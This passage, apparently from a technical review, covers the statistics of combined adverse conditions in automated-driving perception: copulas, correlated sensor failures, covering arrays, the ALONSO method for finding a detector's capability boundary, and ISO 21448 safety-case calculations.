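If three conditions each occur for 1% of driving time, all three might never coincide, or they might always occur together, for 1% of the time. Data on how often each pair coincides narrow this range but don't give an exact figure. If each pair coincides for 0.3% of driving time, all three could coincide for anywhere from zero to 0.3%.

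Engineers therefore need a model of the dependence. One option is to multiply conditional probabilities, as in the rain example:

p(c₁, c₂, c₃) = p(c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁) × p(c₃ | c₁, c₂)

For eight conditions at five levels, the full table has 390,624 free probabilities, far too many to estimate. A Bayesian network reduces the number by leaving out weak links. If each condition depends directly on at most two others, 624 probabilities are enough. But the model's accuracy depends on the choice of links. If an engineer forgets the link from rain to the state of the lens, the model will again underestimate how often they coincide.

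Another option, which suits intensities measured on a continuous scale, is a copula. This is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁(x) is the fraction of time that the first intensity is at most x, F₂(y) is the same for the second intensity and y, and C is the copula. An engineer can estimate F₁ from decades of rainfall records and F₂ from a few months of lens inspections, and needs data on both intensities together only to choose C.

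That choice matters most for the extremes. The table compares three copulas for two conditions, such as rainfall and the share of the lens covered by mud. The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from a two-dimensional bell curve, while the t copula makes joint extremes more common. Both have a correlation of 0.5, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

| Copula | Share of time with both in their worst 1% | Share of time with both in their worst 0.1% |
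|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.0054% |
| t | 0.29% | 0.026% |

The Gaussian and t copulas differ by a factor of about two in the worst 1% and almost five in the worst 0.1%. The worst 0.1% of either condition amounts to fewer than nine hours a year, so records will seldom contain enough joint extremes to determine which copula fits.

The same dependence makes it hard to write down which combinations belong to an operational design domain (ODD). An ODD that allows temperatures from −10 to 35°C and light snowfall includes, on paper, snowfall at 35°C. Christensen and colleagues call such links between parameters almost impossible to define beforehand if they depend on processes as complex as weather. Their method instead derives the ODD from recorded data. It places a smooth bump of height αᵢ around each recorded operating point and combines the bumps as

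α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N)

A new combination is inside the ODD if its α reaches a threshold. The method can describe curved and irregular regions, which a list of separate ranges cannot. It merges nearly identical records without keeping their count, so it shows which combinations belong to the ODD but not how often they occur. A combination far from anything the fleet has recorded stays outside the ODD, even if the fleet will encounter it next winter.

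### When conditions change each other's effects

To calculate a detector's failure rate, engineers need both the joint distribution of conditions and the detector's miss rate in each combination. They often can't work out the miss rate in a combination from the miss rates in single conditions.

One reason is that a detector can tolerate only a limited loss of signal quality, and two conditions can exceed that limit together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a detector needs a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 4 to find a pedestrian, and the ratio is 10 in clear daylight. If thin fog and dusk each halve the ratio, the detector succeeds in either one, where the ratio is 5, but fails when they occur together and the ratio falls to 2.5.

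Some conditions affect each other physically. By day, light from a pedestrian crosses the fog once to reach the camera. On an unlit road at night, the light comes from the car's headlamps, so it crosses the fog twice, like a LiDAR pulse. For a pedestrian 25 metres away in fog with a visibility (MOR) of 50 metres, 22% of the brightness contrast remains by day, but only about 5% of the clear-night contrast remains at night. A tester who measured the effects of fog by day and darkness in clear air, then multiplied them, would overestimate the contrast in fog at night by a factor of more than four. The droplets also reflect headlamp light straight back into the camera, which adds noise.

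Low sun and a dirty windscreen interact even more strongly. The brightness of a pixel behind dirt is (1 − m)J + mS. Suppose the dirt blocks a share m = 0.2 of the light, a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of J = 0.1, the wall behind it has J = 0.5, and the pixel saturates at 1.

- Under an overcast sky, the dirt's own brightness S might be 0.3. The coat comes out at 0.14 and the wall at 0.46, so the pedestrian is easy to see.
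- With low sun on the glass, S might be 5. The coat comes out at 1.08 and the wall at 1.4, so both saturate and the pedestrian disappears.

Dirt on the glass in front of a camera and sun just outside the camera's view each do little harm alone, but together they scatter light across the image and can saturate it. A shorter exposure would prevent the saturation, but the scattered light would still add noise.

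Rain also changes the road and the traffic. A test that adds rain streaks to a night image of a dry road therefore includes both conditions but leaves out most of their combined effects, such as headlamp reflections on the wet road.

Interactions can also help. Fog can hide a low sun, and a shower can wash dust off a lens.

Possenti and colleagues classify such cases as "synergistic" faults, in which several causes interact and their combined effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects. They found little earlier work on these faults. One testing framework injects several faults at once only if the same environmental condition causes them all, and one benchmark adds noise to the camera and the LiDAR at the same time.

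### The order of corruptions

When a tester combines simulated conditions, the result can depend on which one they apply first. For example, the same coat and wall might be 25 metres away in the 50-metre fog, with a fog brightness of 0.8. The tester also darkens the image to represent late dusk, which multiplies every value by 0.1.

| Order | Coat | Wall | How much brighter the wall is |
|---|---|---|---|
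| Fog, then darkening | 0.064 | 0.073 | 14% |
| Darkening, then fog | 0.624 | 0.633 | 1.4% |

In the second image, the fog over the dark street is as bright as it would be at noon. The difference between coat and wall is about 0.009 in both images, but the background in the second is nearly ten times as bright. The fog in that image would have to be darker to match the dusk.

The order of noise and blur matters too. Averaging each pixel over a 5 by 5 square reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a fifth, so adding noise before the blur gives a much smoother image than adding it afterwards. In a camera, blur from fog or an unfocused lens comes first, because the noise arises in the sensor.

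The right order for applying effects follows the light from the scene through the camera: the surfaces in the scene, the lamps and sky that light them, the air, the dirt on the lens, the sensor, and finally the image processing. Li and colleagues follow the first part of this sequence in their weather edits. An order that suits one pair of effects may be wrong for another, so using one fixed sequence for the whole toolkit is safer than setting the order separately for each test.

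Six corruptions form 57 combinations of two or more, but 1,950 if each order of applying them counts separately. Some of these orders give identical images. For example, inverting an image's colours and rotating it by 90 degrees gives the same result in either order.

### Conditions that impair several sensors at once

Manufacturers fit several sensors partly so that one can detect what another misses. This works less well when the same condition impairs them all. In Possenti and colleagues' table of faults, fog affects the camera and LiDAR, while rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt on the sensor covers affect camera, LiDAR and radar to different degrees.

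As an invented example, suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 0.1% of vehicles in clear air and 20% in fog, and that 1% of vehicles are in fog. Each sensor's average miss rate is then 0.299%. Multiplying the two averages suggests that both sensors miss the same vehicle about nine times in a million. But even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the true figure is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004

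or 400 in a million, about 45 times as high. Neither sensor has any influence on the other. Their misses coincide because they share the fog.

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, calculated the effect for three identical sensors that vote. The system makes an error when at least two of the three do. With independent errors, the number of sensors in error, k, follows the binomial distribution:

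P(k) = (3 choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)³⁻ᵏ

Here p is the probability that one sensor errs in one measurement cycle. When p is small, the system's error probability is about 3p².

The alternative is the beta-binomial model, in which p varies over time according to a beta distribution and all three sensors share the same p at any moment. This suits shared weather, which raises every sensor's p together. The beta distribution's two parameters are p̄(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)/ρ, where p̄ is the average of p and ρ is the correlation between two sensors' errors. For rare errors, ρ is almost exactly the probability that a second sensor errs when the first does.

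Each sensor in the example averages 10⁻⁷ errors per hour and measures every 0.05 seconds, so p̄ is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per cycle. The table's 1% and 30% rows come from applying the beta-binomial formula to the same example.

| Chance that a second sensor errs when one does | System errors per hour |
|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10⁻¹² (independent) | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 30% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
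| 100% | 10⁻⁷ |

A correlation of just 10⁻⁵ multiplies the system's error rate by about seven million. Berk and colleagues used a different correlated model for this figure because the beta-binomial model has numerical problems at such small correlations. Three sensors are still far better than one at that level, but at a correlation of 30% they remove less than half of the errors. A dense fog bank or a coat of ice could easily produce a correlation that high while it lasts.

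The model is much simpler than real vehicles, which mix different kinds of sensor and use software that weighs the measurements instead of counting votes. Berk and colleagues expect such software to do better than voting. The main difficulty is that nobody knows ρ in advance, and measuring a correlation of 10⁻⁵ between errors this rare would take an extremely long test drive. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried to estimate the reliability of individual sensors by comparing redundant ones in driving data from Waymo. Their estimates were close to the true values but were not robust to changes in the method's parameters.

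It is more practical to record several sensors in the same weather and measure their joint misses directly. Testing each sensor in separate weather would not show which errors coincide. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) carried out the recording step in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, using radar, LiDAR and camera to observe a car in adjustable rain and fog, by day and by night.

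### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem with programs that have many settings, and they often use covering arrays to shorten the list of tests. A t-way covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any t conditions appears at least once. For t = 2, dense fog appears with every level of rain, with every level of darkness and so on, but not necessarily with every pair of rain and darkness levels.

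Two conditions with five levels each have 25 combinations, so a two-way array needs at least 25 tests. For six conditions, 25 are enough. The tester picks two numbers i and j between 0 and 4 and sets the conditions to the levels

i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j, i + 4j

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The levels of any two conditions determine i and j, so each pair of levels appears exactly once. For eight conditions, 25 tests are too few, but 45 are enough with a simple extension of this design. That is about one in 8,700 of the full set.

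With v levels per condition, t-way coverage needs at least vᵗ tests. At five levels, this lower bound is 125 tests for triples and 625 for combinations of four, but the minimum for eight conditions is higher in both cases.

A two-way array can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. With 45 tests, it includes at most 45 of the 125 combinations of levels for any three conditions, or 36%. It can also miss a failure that occurs only between two levels, such as at a visibility of 120 metres when the tests use 100 and 200. And it contains each pair of levels about equally often, so its average result does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

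Weather also causes a problem that is less common in software. A program usually works with most combinations of settings, so a crash stands out. In a balanced array with eight weather conditions, each test includes an average of 6.4 of them. A detector would probably fail nearly every test, because hardly anything is visible in fog, snow, darkness and mud together. The tester would then learn nothing about thin fog with light rain.

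Testing each pair with the other six conditions absent avoids this. It takes 481 tests, made up of 16 combinations for each of the 28 pairs, 32 tests of a single condition, and the clear case. Adding every triple brings the total to 4,065. Testers also have to remove impossible combinations, and each test needs enough scenes to measure a miss rate. Covering arrays are most useful for finding software faults, such as a fog monitor that crashes when the wipers are on, and less useful for mapping gradual losses of performance.

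### Experiments with composed corruptions

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of combined corruptions in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*. They trained classifiers of handwritten characters, small objects and faces on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, rotation by 90 degrees, or a swirl. They then tested the classifiers on 160 combinations absent from training, made up of all 30 ordered pairs, 40 combinations of three corruptions, and 30 each of four, five and six.

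They compared three ways of training:

- Ordinary training used all seven kinds of image together.
- Contrastive training also pushed the network to represent the same picture in the same way under every corruption.
- Modular training added a separate module for each corruption, which learned to undo its effect inside the network.

Contrastive training improved accuracy on the combinations only slightly, while the modular network consistently did best. A network's accuracy on combinations did not correlate with how similarly its neurons responded to the single corruptions. Robustness to rain and to darkness separately is therefore weak evidence of robustness to rain at night.

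The modular network had an advantage, though, because Mason and colleagues applied exactly the modules for the corruptions in each test image, in a set order. A car would first have to work out which conditions are present, and this is harder in mixed weather. The corruptions also included inverted colours and swirls, which weather does not produce, so the result is more useful as evidence about how networks generalise than as a forecast for driving.

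Combined corruptions still receive little attention. The benchmark review in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) mentions them only briefly in its main text and puts the details in a supplement.

Real combinations also vary across the image, as when mud covers one corner and fog hides the distance. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) tested vehicle detection in drone images under both compound corruptions and corruptions limited to part of the image. A baseline detector kept 95.8% of its clean score when a central patch covering a quarter of the image was blurred, and 93.0% when half was blurred. The paper's own method kept 98.2% and 97.0%. But its lead over a simpler alternative that weights its specialised sub-networks equally was smaller than when the corruption covered the whole image.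 The method describes the reliability of the image as a whole, so it can't fully account for corruption in only one part.

### Mapping a detector's capability boundary

A developer may not need a detector's exact score in every combination of conditions if they know its capability boundary, which separates the conditions in which the detector meets its performance requirement from those in which it does not. Li and colleagues designed their method, ALONSO, to find this boundary with as few tests as possible.

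ALONSO uses their edited KITTI images, with nine levels from 0 to 1 for each of the five conditions (fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground). At most three vary at once. Leaving out rain with falling snow gives nine pairs and seven triples, so the number of settings is

1 + 5 × 8 + 9 × 8² + 7 × 8³ = 4,201

To check the method, Li and colleagues ran three detectors at all of these settings: YOLO11s, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR-L. They measured performance by the F1 score:

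F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of vehicles found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of vehicles missed, each summed over all the images. The requirement was an F1 of at least 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear weather. This is modest, since a detector that finds only 49 of 100 vehicles and makes no false detections scores 0.66 and passes. The boundaries are useful for studying the method but are not limits for safe driving.

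| Detector | F1 in clear weather | Settings that meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 (72%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 489 (12%) |

The percentages are shares of the settings on the grid, not of driving time. If a car drives mostly in clear weather, even RT-DETR-L could meet the requirement most of the time.

The best detector in clear weather is not always the best in a combination of conditions. With fog at 0.5 (a visibility of 100 metres) and low light at its strongest, YOLO11s scores 0.643 and fails the requirement, while Faster R-CNN (0.663) and RT-DETR-L (0.667) pass. These margins are small, but at 2,626 settings, or 63% of the grid, at least one of the three detectors meets the requirement and at least one does not.

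### How ALONSO chooses its tests

Three conditions at nine levels make 729 settings. ALONSO tests a few and estimates the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For each untested setting, the model gives an expected F1, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The probability that the setting meets the requirement is then

p = Φ((μ − 0.65)/σ)

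where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The search goes as follows:

1. ALONSO tests the centre and the eight corners of the grid, plus two random settings.
2. It fits the model and calculates p(1 − p) for every untested setting. This is 0.25 when p is a half and close to 0 when the answer is nearly certain. The sum over all settings measures the total uncertainty about the boundary.
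3. It picks up to 16 candidates, half for being close to the threshold relative to their uncertainty and half for having the largest σ.
4. For each candidate, it calculates how much a test there should reduce the total uncertainty. It then tests the best one and refits the model.
5. It stops when, three times in a row, at most 10% of the settings are untested and have a 90% range that includes 0.65.

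Testing a setting with a more predictable result can be more useful than testing the most uncertain one, if it reveals more about the surrounding settings. In one search over fog and low light, the fifteenth test was at a setting where the model already predicted an 82% chance of passing. The prediction for another candidate was less certain, but testing that candidate would have revealed less about the settings around it.

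For the triples of conditions in which a detector passed at some settings and failed at others, ALONSO needed an average of 69.3 tests out of 729. Its efficiency relative to testing the full grid rose with the number of conditions, from 1.65 times for one condition to 4.5 times for two and 10.8 times for three, counting tests until the boundary became and stayed accurate. ALONSO stops at three conditions, so its results don't show how the number of tests would grow for five or eight.

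A good search rule matters much more than the Gaussian process alone. With the same model but random tests, only 58 of 190 searches reached lasting accuracy within 128 tests, while all 190 did with ALONSO. An older rule called expected feasibility needed almost as few tests, averaging 68.9 against ALONSO's 67.5. ALONSO's main advantage over it was more reliable stopping. When the searches stopped, 188 of ALONSO's 190 had at most 5% errors in each direction, compared with 174 for expected feasibility.

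Both of ALONSO's failures occurred in searches where Faster R-CNN failed at only a few settings, six in one and thirteen in the other. ALONSO wrongly passed one of these settings in each search. A rule that stops testing when few settings are uncertain will tend to overlook small regions of failure, even though a car may meet those conditions every winter. Testers can reduce this risk by adding tests at the combinations that occur most often, however confident the model is.

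### What the boundary depends on

Developers can't reuse one detector's pass-or-fail boundary for another. Li and colleagues checked predictions at settings between the levels of the grid and found that 0.95% of decisions were wrong with a detector's own boundary, compared with 34.5% with another detector's. A shared boundary shape, raised or lowered to match each detector, still got 12.3% wrong for the same number of tests. Detectors therefore differ in how they respond to fog relative to darkness, as well as in how good they are overall. A software update could also shift the boundary, so new tests are needed after each one.

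The boundary also depends on the scenes. In one KITTI drive, YOLO11s met the requirement in three consecutive frames with either fog or low light alone at 0.25. With both at that level, it found two of the four vehicles in the first frame, one in the second and two in the third, so it failed only in the second. Across the dataset, the result switched between pass and fail in 11% of pairs of consecutive frames in clear weather, and in 17% with both conditions. A boundary measured over thousands of images averages out these changes, so it can't show whether the detector will find the van ahead at a particular moment.

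Li and colleagues tried to predict the boundary for a new frame from its clear image and tested frames of the same drive. They got 77.8% of the decisions right with no tests on the new frame, and 82.0% after four tests. After those four tests, the method still wrongly passed 16% of the settings at which the detector failed.

Even this accuracy depended on having tested frames from nearby on the same road, which a car on a new road does not have. Copying the results of the most similar-looking tested frame gave 24% wrong decisions when the held-out frames were chosen at random. When the held-out frames were a continuous stretch of the drive, it gave 39%, slightly worse than using the drive's average.

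Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route. The boundaries may not hold, because Agnihotri and colleagues found that models' scores in simulated fog poorly predicted their scores in real fog. The easiest check would be to record a few common combinations close to the predicted boundary, such as thin fog at dusk, and see whether the detector passes and fails where the simulation predicts.

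## How condition estimates enter a safety argument

A safety argument combines how often each condition occurs with how often the vehicle fails in it, and compares the resulting risk with a limit. In ISO 21448 this limit is the acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. Developers use a validation target, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour, to argue that they have met the criterion.

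The standard gives several rationales for choosing the limit. One is a positive risk balance, meaning that the system causes less harm than human drivers do. Another is reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Putze and colleagues point out that the standard permits purely qualitative criteria, although its examples are quantitative.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Drivers can do so in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In an invented example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. This gives a limit of 0.15 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, which a safety factor makes stricter.

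### How long a test has to be

The length of a test without failures follows from the same calculation as the upper bound for a condition that never appears in the data. If the highest acceptable rate is A per hour, and a system at that limit should pass with a probability of at most α, the probability of no event in τ hours, exp(−Aτ), must equal α, so

τ = −ln(α)/A

For a limit of one event per million hours and α = 0.05, which means 95% confidence, τ is about 3 million hours. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need over eight years, and their software would probably change several times in that period. (The formula in ISO 21448 uses α for the confidence itself, so α there would be 0.95.)

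Even a system ten times better than the limit has a 26% chance of failing this test by having at least one event in 3 million hours. After an event, the developers can't simply extend the test, because that would give unsafe systems a second chance to pass by luck.

The test length depends heavily on the required confidence. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, calculate that 99% confidence takes 4.6 times as much driving as the standard's example. (They give the example's confidence as 67%, but a factor of 4.6 corresponds to 63%.)

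The formula also assumes that events are independent and that the test contains every condition in its real proportion.

### From harm to hazardous behaviour

Most hazardous behaviour doesn't injure anyone, so developers can accept more of it than of injuries. An annex to ISO 21448 expresses this as

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

- A_H is the acceptable rate of a given harm.
- R_HB is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour that can cause it.
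- P(E|HB) is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm.
- P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can then control the situation.
- P(S|C) is the probability that the result reaches the given harm severity.

As an invented example, suppose a LiDAR mistakes spray for an obstacle and the car brakes hard. Another car is close behind in 5% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a crash in 20% of those, and 1% of the crashes cause a severe injury. Each time the car brakes for spray, the chance of a severe injury is therefore 1 in 10,000. If the limit is one severe injury per 100 million hours, the car may brake for spray once per 10,000 hours. Testing for that braking rate takes 30,000 hours, while testing for the injury rate directly would take 300 million.

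One of Putze and colleagues' three objections to the formula is that its probabilities leave out relevant circumstances. P(S|C) should be P(S|C, E, HB), because the injuries depend on how the crash happened. Spray occurs mostly on wet, fast roads, where a rear-end crash is likely to be worse than average. Averaging over all rear-end crashes would therefore set the acceptable rate of false braking too high.

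The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, but several can cause the same harm. If ten behaviours each used the whole limit, the total risk would be ten times too high. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a similar gap in ISO 26262, under which developers usually treat hazards one at a time and are not explicitly required to quantify the net risk of the whole system. The BMW framework addresses this by giving each hazardous scenario a share of the total limit.

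Finally, the annex assumes that the three probabilities are available from field data, as if they were the same for every system. A car that can drive itself only while following another vehicle will be behind trucks more often than a human driver is, so its probability of being hit by ice from a truck's roof is different.

Putze and colleagues propose adding up the risk over all known combinations of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E (the moment when the hazard meets a situation in which it can do harm):

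P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

Here P(H) is the probability of the harm over a fixed period of driving. The sum is an upper bound because it can count the same harm twice. For example, if a car with a dirty lens hits someone in fog, the harm may be counted under both conditions. Developers can subtract such overlaps, but then they must estimate how often the conditions coincide.

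The third factor matters because traffic changes with the weather. Suppose a car encounters a stopped vehicle once per 1,000 hours overall but once per 100 hours in fog. Using the overall rate for fog would underestimate the risk there by a factor of ten. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence if they use exposure to a scenario to argue for a lower risk.

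### Estimating the condition and the failure separately

The rate of hazardous behaviour can itself be divided into two parts:

E[HB] = P(HB|trigger) × E[trigger]

E[trigger] is how often the triggering condition occurs, per hour or per kilometre, and P(HB|trigger) is the probability that the system then behaves hazardously. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) proposed this approach, and ISO 21448 adopted it in an annex.

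One example is a car that must brake for stationary objects. If the car encounters fewer than one such object per 100 km and fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them, it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km.

Each of these bounds has its own error allowance, which is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the allowances are α₁ and α₂, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most α₁ + α₂, so the confidence in the product is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). Two bounds at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence in the product, so a developer who needs 95% might use allowances of 2% and 3%.

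Vaicenavicius and colleagues also calculate how much data the method needs. Suppose the limit is one collision per million kilometres, and they split it into limits of one object per 1,000 km and one failure per 1,000 objects. If the true rates are half these limits, 26,498 km of road and 15,922 approaches to objects give each estimate at least an 80% chance of success, with an overall confidence of 90%. A direct test would need 2.3 million km without a collision to reach the same confidence.

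But the saving depends on developers staging or simulating most of the 15,922 approaches, because at one object per 2,000 km, a car would have to drive about 32 million km to meet that many. Similarly, weather records can show how often fog occurs, but the failure rate in fog has to come from recordings in fog, a weather chamber or a simulator.

### A safety case with perception conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Salay and colleagues' template starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divides it among hazardous scenarios, such as approaching a stopped car. For each scenario, it multiplies upper bounds on three quantities: how often the scenario occurs, how likely a dangerous series of perception errors is, and how likely those errors are to cause a crash.

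The second quantity depends on the weather, the light and other conditions that affect perception, so the template divides it further:

P(errors | scenario) = Σ P(errors | scenario, c) × P(c | scenario)

The sum covers each listed condition c and an ordinary class for everything else. Each listed condition needs an upper bound on its error probability and both upper and lower bounds on its share. The lower bound limits how large the ordinary class can be. For example, if crowded scenes make up at least 2.7% of the total, ordinary scenes make up at most 97.3%.

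Salay and colleagues applied the template to an older LiDAR detector, PointPillars, with crowded scenes as the only listed condition. They found that the car could hit a stopped vehicle only if the detector missed it in at least 14 frames during an approach lasting up to 55 frames.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes, upper bound | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
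| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on at least 14 misses in an approach | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0011% | 0.0089% |

Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the estimated risk, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. Their upper bound is high because it rests on only 67 frames, so it would be sensible to test more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector. A rare weather condition can also dominate a safety case because so few frames of it were tested.

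The final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At ten frames per second, this allows one crash every 126 hours, which is far too many for a real car. Some assumptions are very cautious, including that there is a stopped car at every intersection and that every dangerous series of misses leads to a crash.

The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that misses in successive frames are independent. A detector that fails to recognise an unusual car may miss it in every frame, and the probability of a dangerous series could then be close to the 6.7% miss rate for one frame instead of about 1 in 87,000. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem for unusual cars, and it could also arise when dense fog hides a car throughout the approach. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid it by assuming the worst possible dependence between frames.

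### How a rare condition can dominate the total

Like the miss rates for clear weather and fog, failure rates combine into a weighted average:

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

In an invented example, the condition is present for 0.5% of driving time (q). The failure rate is one per 1,000 hours inside the condition (r₁) and one per million hours outside it (r₀). The table shows how errors in these estimates affect the total failure rate.

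| Case | Failures inside the condition, per million hours of all driving | Failures outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| True share of the condition is 1.5% | 15.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| True failure rate inside is twice as high | 10.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| True failure rate outside is half as high | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The condition is present for one hour in 200 but causes about five sixths of the failures, so halving the failure rate in ordinary weather would reduce the total by only 8%. If the condition is actually present for 1.5% of hours, the total rises from about 6 to 16 failures per million hours, although the detector hasn't changed.

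An error of this size in the share is plausible if the developer doesn't weight the weather records by the fleet's driving hours. The safety argument should therefore give the total as a range, based on the ranges for q and r₁. If the range extends above the limit, the table shows which estimate to improve first.

For failures that happen only on entering a condition, Werling and colleagues instead multiply the number of encounters per hour by the probability of failure in each.

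### Ten ways to shorten road testing

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, using automatic emergency braking as their example. They rated each by whether its effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity, what developers still need before they can use it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internal design. They acknowledged that the ratings are subjective.

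| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous behaviour that does no harm | Overlooked links between the probabilities |
| Divide the hazardous behaviour | Estimates the trigger and the response separately | Results from an earlier system may not apply |
| Use redundancy | Tests each sensor channel separately | Shared weather can make channels fail together |
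| Lower the required confidence | Accepts a higher chance of error | Hard to justify |
| Test sequentially | Evaluates the data as they arrive | Error limits hold only with suitably strict settings |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from earlier systems | No standard way to express that knowledge |
| Choose demanding routes | Produces more failures per kilometre | No proven way to correct for the unusual routes |
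| Analyse extreme values | Extrapolates from near misses | Depends on how engineers define a near miss |
| Replay old recordings | Reuses earlier driving | New sensors would have recorded different data |
| Test chosen scenarios | Stages or simulates rare situations | No agreed measure of sufficient coverage |

Betschinske and colleagues found that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace road testing.

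Choosing demanding routes can over-represent bad weather in a test. If fog makes up 1% of normal driving but half of the test, each failure in fog should have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each failure outside it a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. This correction, called importance sampling, is common in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published use of it in road tests. It gives the wrong answer if the foggy test routes differ from ordinary foggy driving in some other way, such as having less traffic.

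A Bayesian calculation can shorten the test without adding any evidence. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what the developers believe before the test. With a flat prior, showing with 95% probability that the rate is below one event per million hours again takes 3 million hours. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, reduces this to 1.9 million hours because it gives more weight to very low failure rates. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

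### Where the argument can fail

A sum over triggering conditions includes only the listed ones, and no method can prove that the list is complete. The template of Salay and colleagues therefore includes a separate allowance for scenarios that the analysis missed. They suggest basing it on a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% for everything else. But those crashes involved human drivers, so the 0.6% doesn't account for failures specific to machine perception, such as braking for spray that a LiDAR registers as a wall.

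The template also classes unlisted perception conditions as ordinary. If dust storms aren't on the list, the calculation gives them the low failure rate of clear weather. Salay and colleagues plan to separate unlisted conditions from truly ordinary ones.

Dividing the risk by condition doesn't shorten the test for unlisted conditions, because developers can't stage a condition they haven't thought of. After 300,000 hours without a failure from an unlisted condition, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 10 per million hours at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1 per million would take 30 million failure-free hours. This is a strong reason to keep testing on the road. Developers can learn faster by also investigating harmless perception errors, which are much more common, but they then have to estimate how often such errors become dangerous.

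Failure rates from simulation add a different uncertainty, because the simulated sensors may be unrealistic. Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters with a partly blocked lane and estimated 1.12 ± 0.22 severe or fatal injuries per million hours. That margin covers only the randomness of the simulation. Simulating ten million encounters would reduce it to 0.02 but would not correct errors caused by unrealistic sensors. Models' scores in synthetic fog have been a poor guide to their scores in real fog, so a simulated failure rate needs an additional margin based on real recordings.

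The frequencies can also change with the system's own decisions. If a software update sends cars along a quieter road through a foggy valley, q might rise from 0.5% to 1.5% without any change in the climate. A car that stops in fog spends less time driving in it but may become an obstacle for others. Salay and colleagues consider exposure to a scenario largely independent of the detector, except when the driving software accounts for the detector's weaknesses. A well-designed system will often do this, for example by avoiding busy roads if its detector performs poorly there. Developers therefore need to recalculate exposure when they change the route planner or the rules for stopping, even if they don't change the perception software.

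### Restricting operation

If a condition is too risky, the developer can exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD). The traffic-jam system that Werling and colleagues use as an example doesn't operate in rain. When rain starts, the system prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond in time, the car stops in its lane.

Werling and colleagues think the most powerful way to reduce risk is to change what the system is meant to do, but such a change can also make the acceptance criterion stricter. Suppose human drivers cause one severe injury per million hours in dry weather and five in rain, and that rain makes up 10% of driving time. Human drivers then average 1.4 severe injuries per million hours. A system that drives in all weather has to stay below 1.4, while one that drives only when it is dry has to stay below 1.

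A restriction can be narrower than a ban on a whole condition. The simulated risk in the partly blocked lane was over seven times the limit for the entire system. In the analysis, the car's speed contributed most to this risk, but a lower top speed would have made the system available much less often, so Werling and colleagues limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

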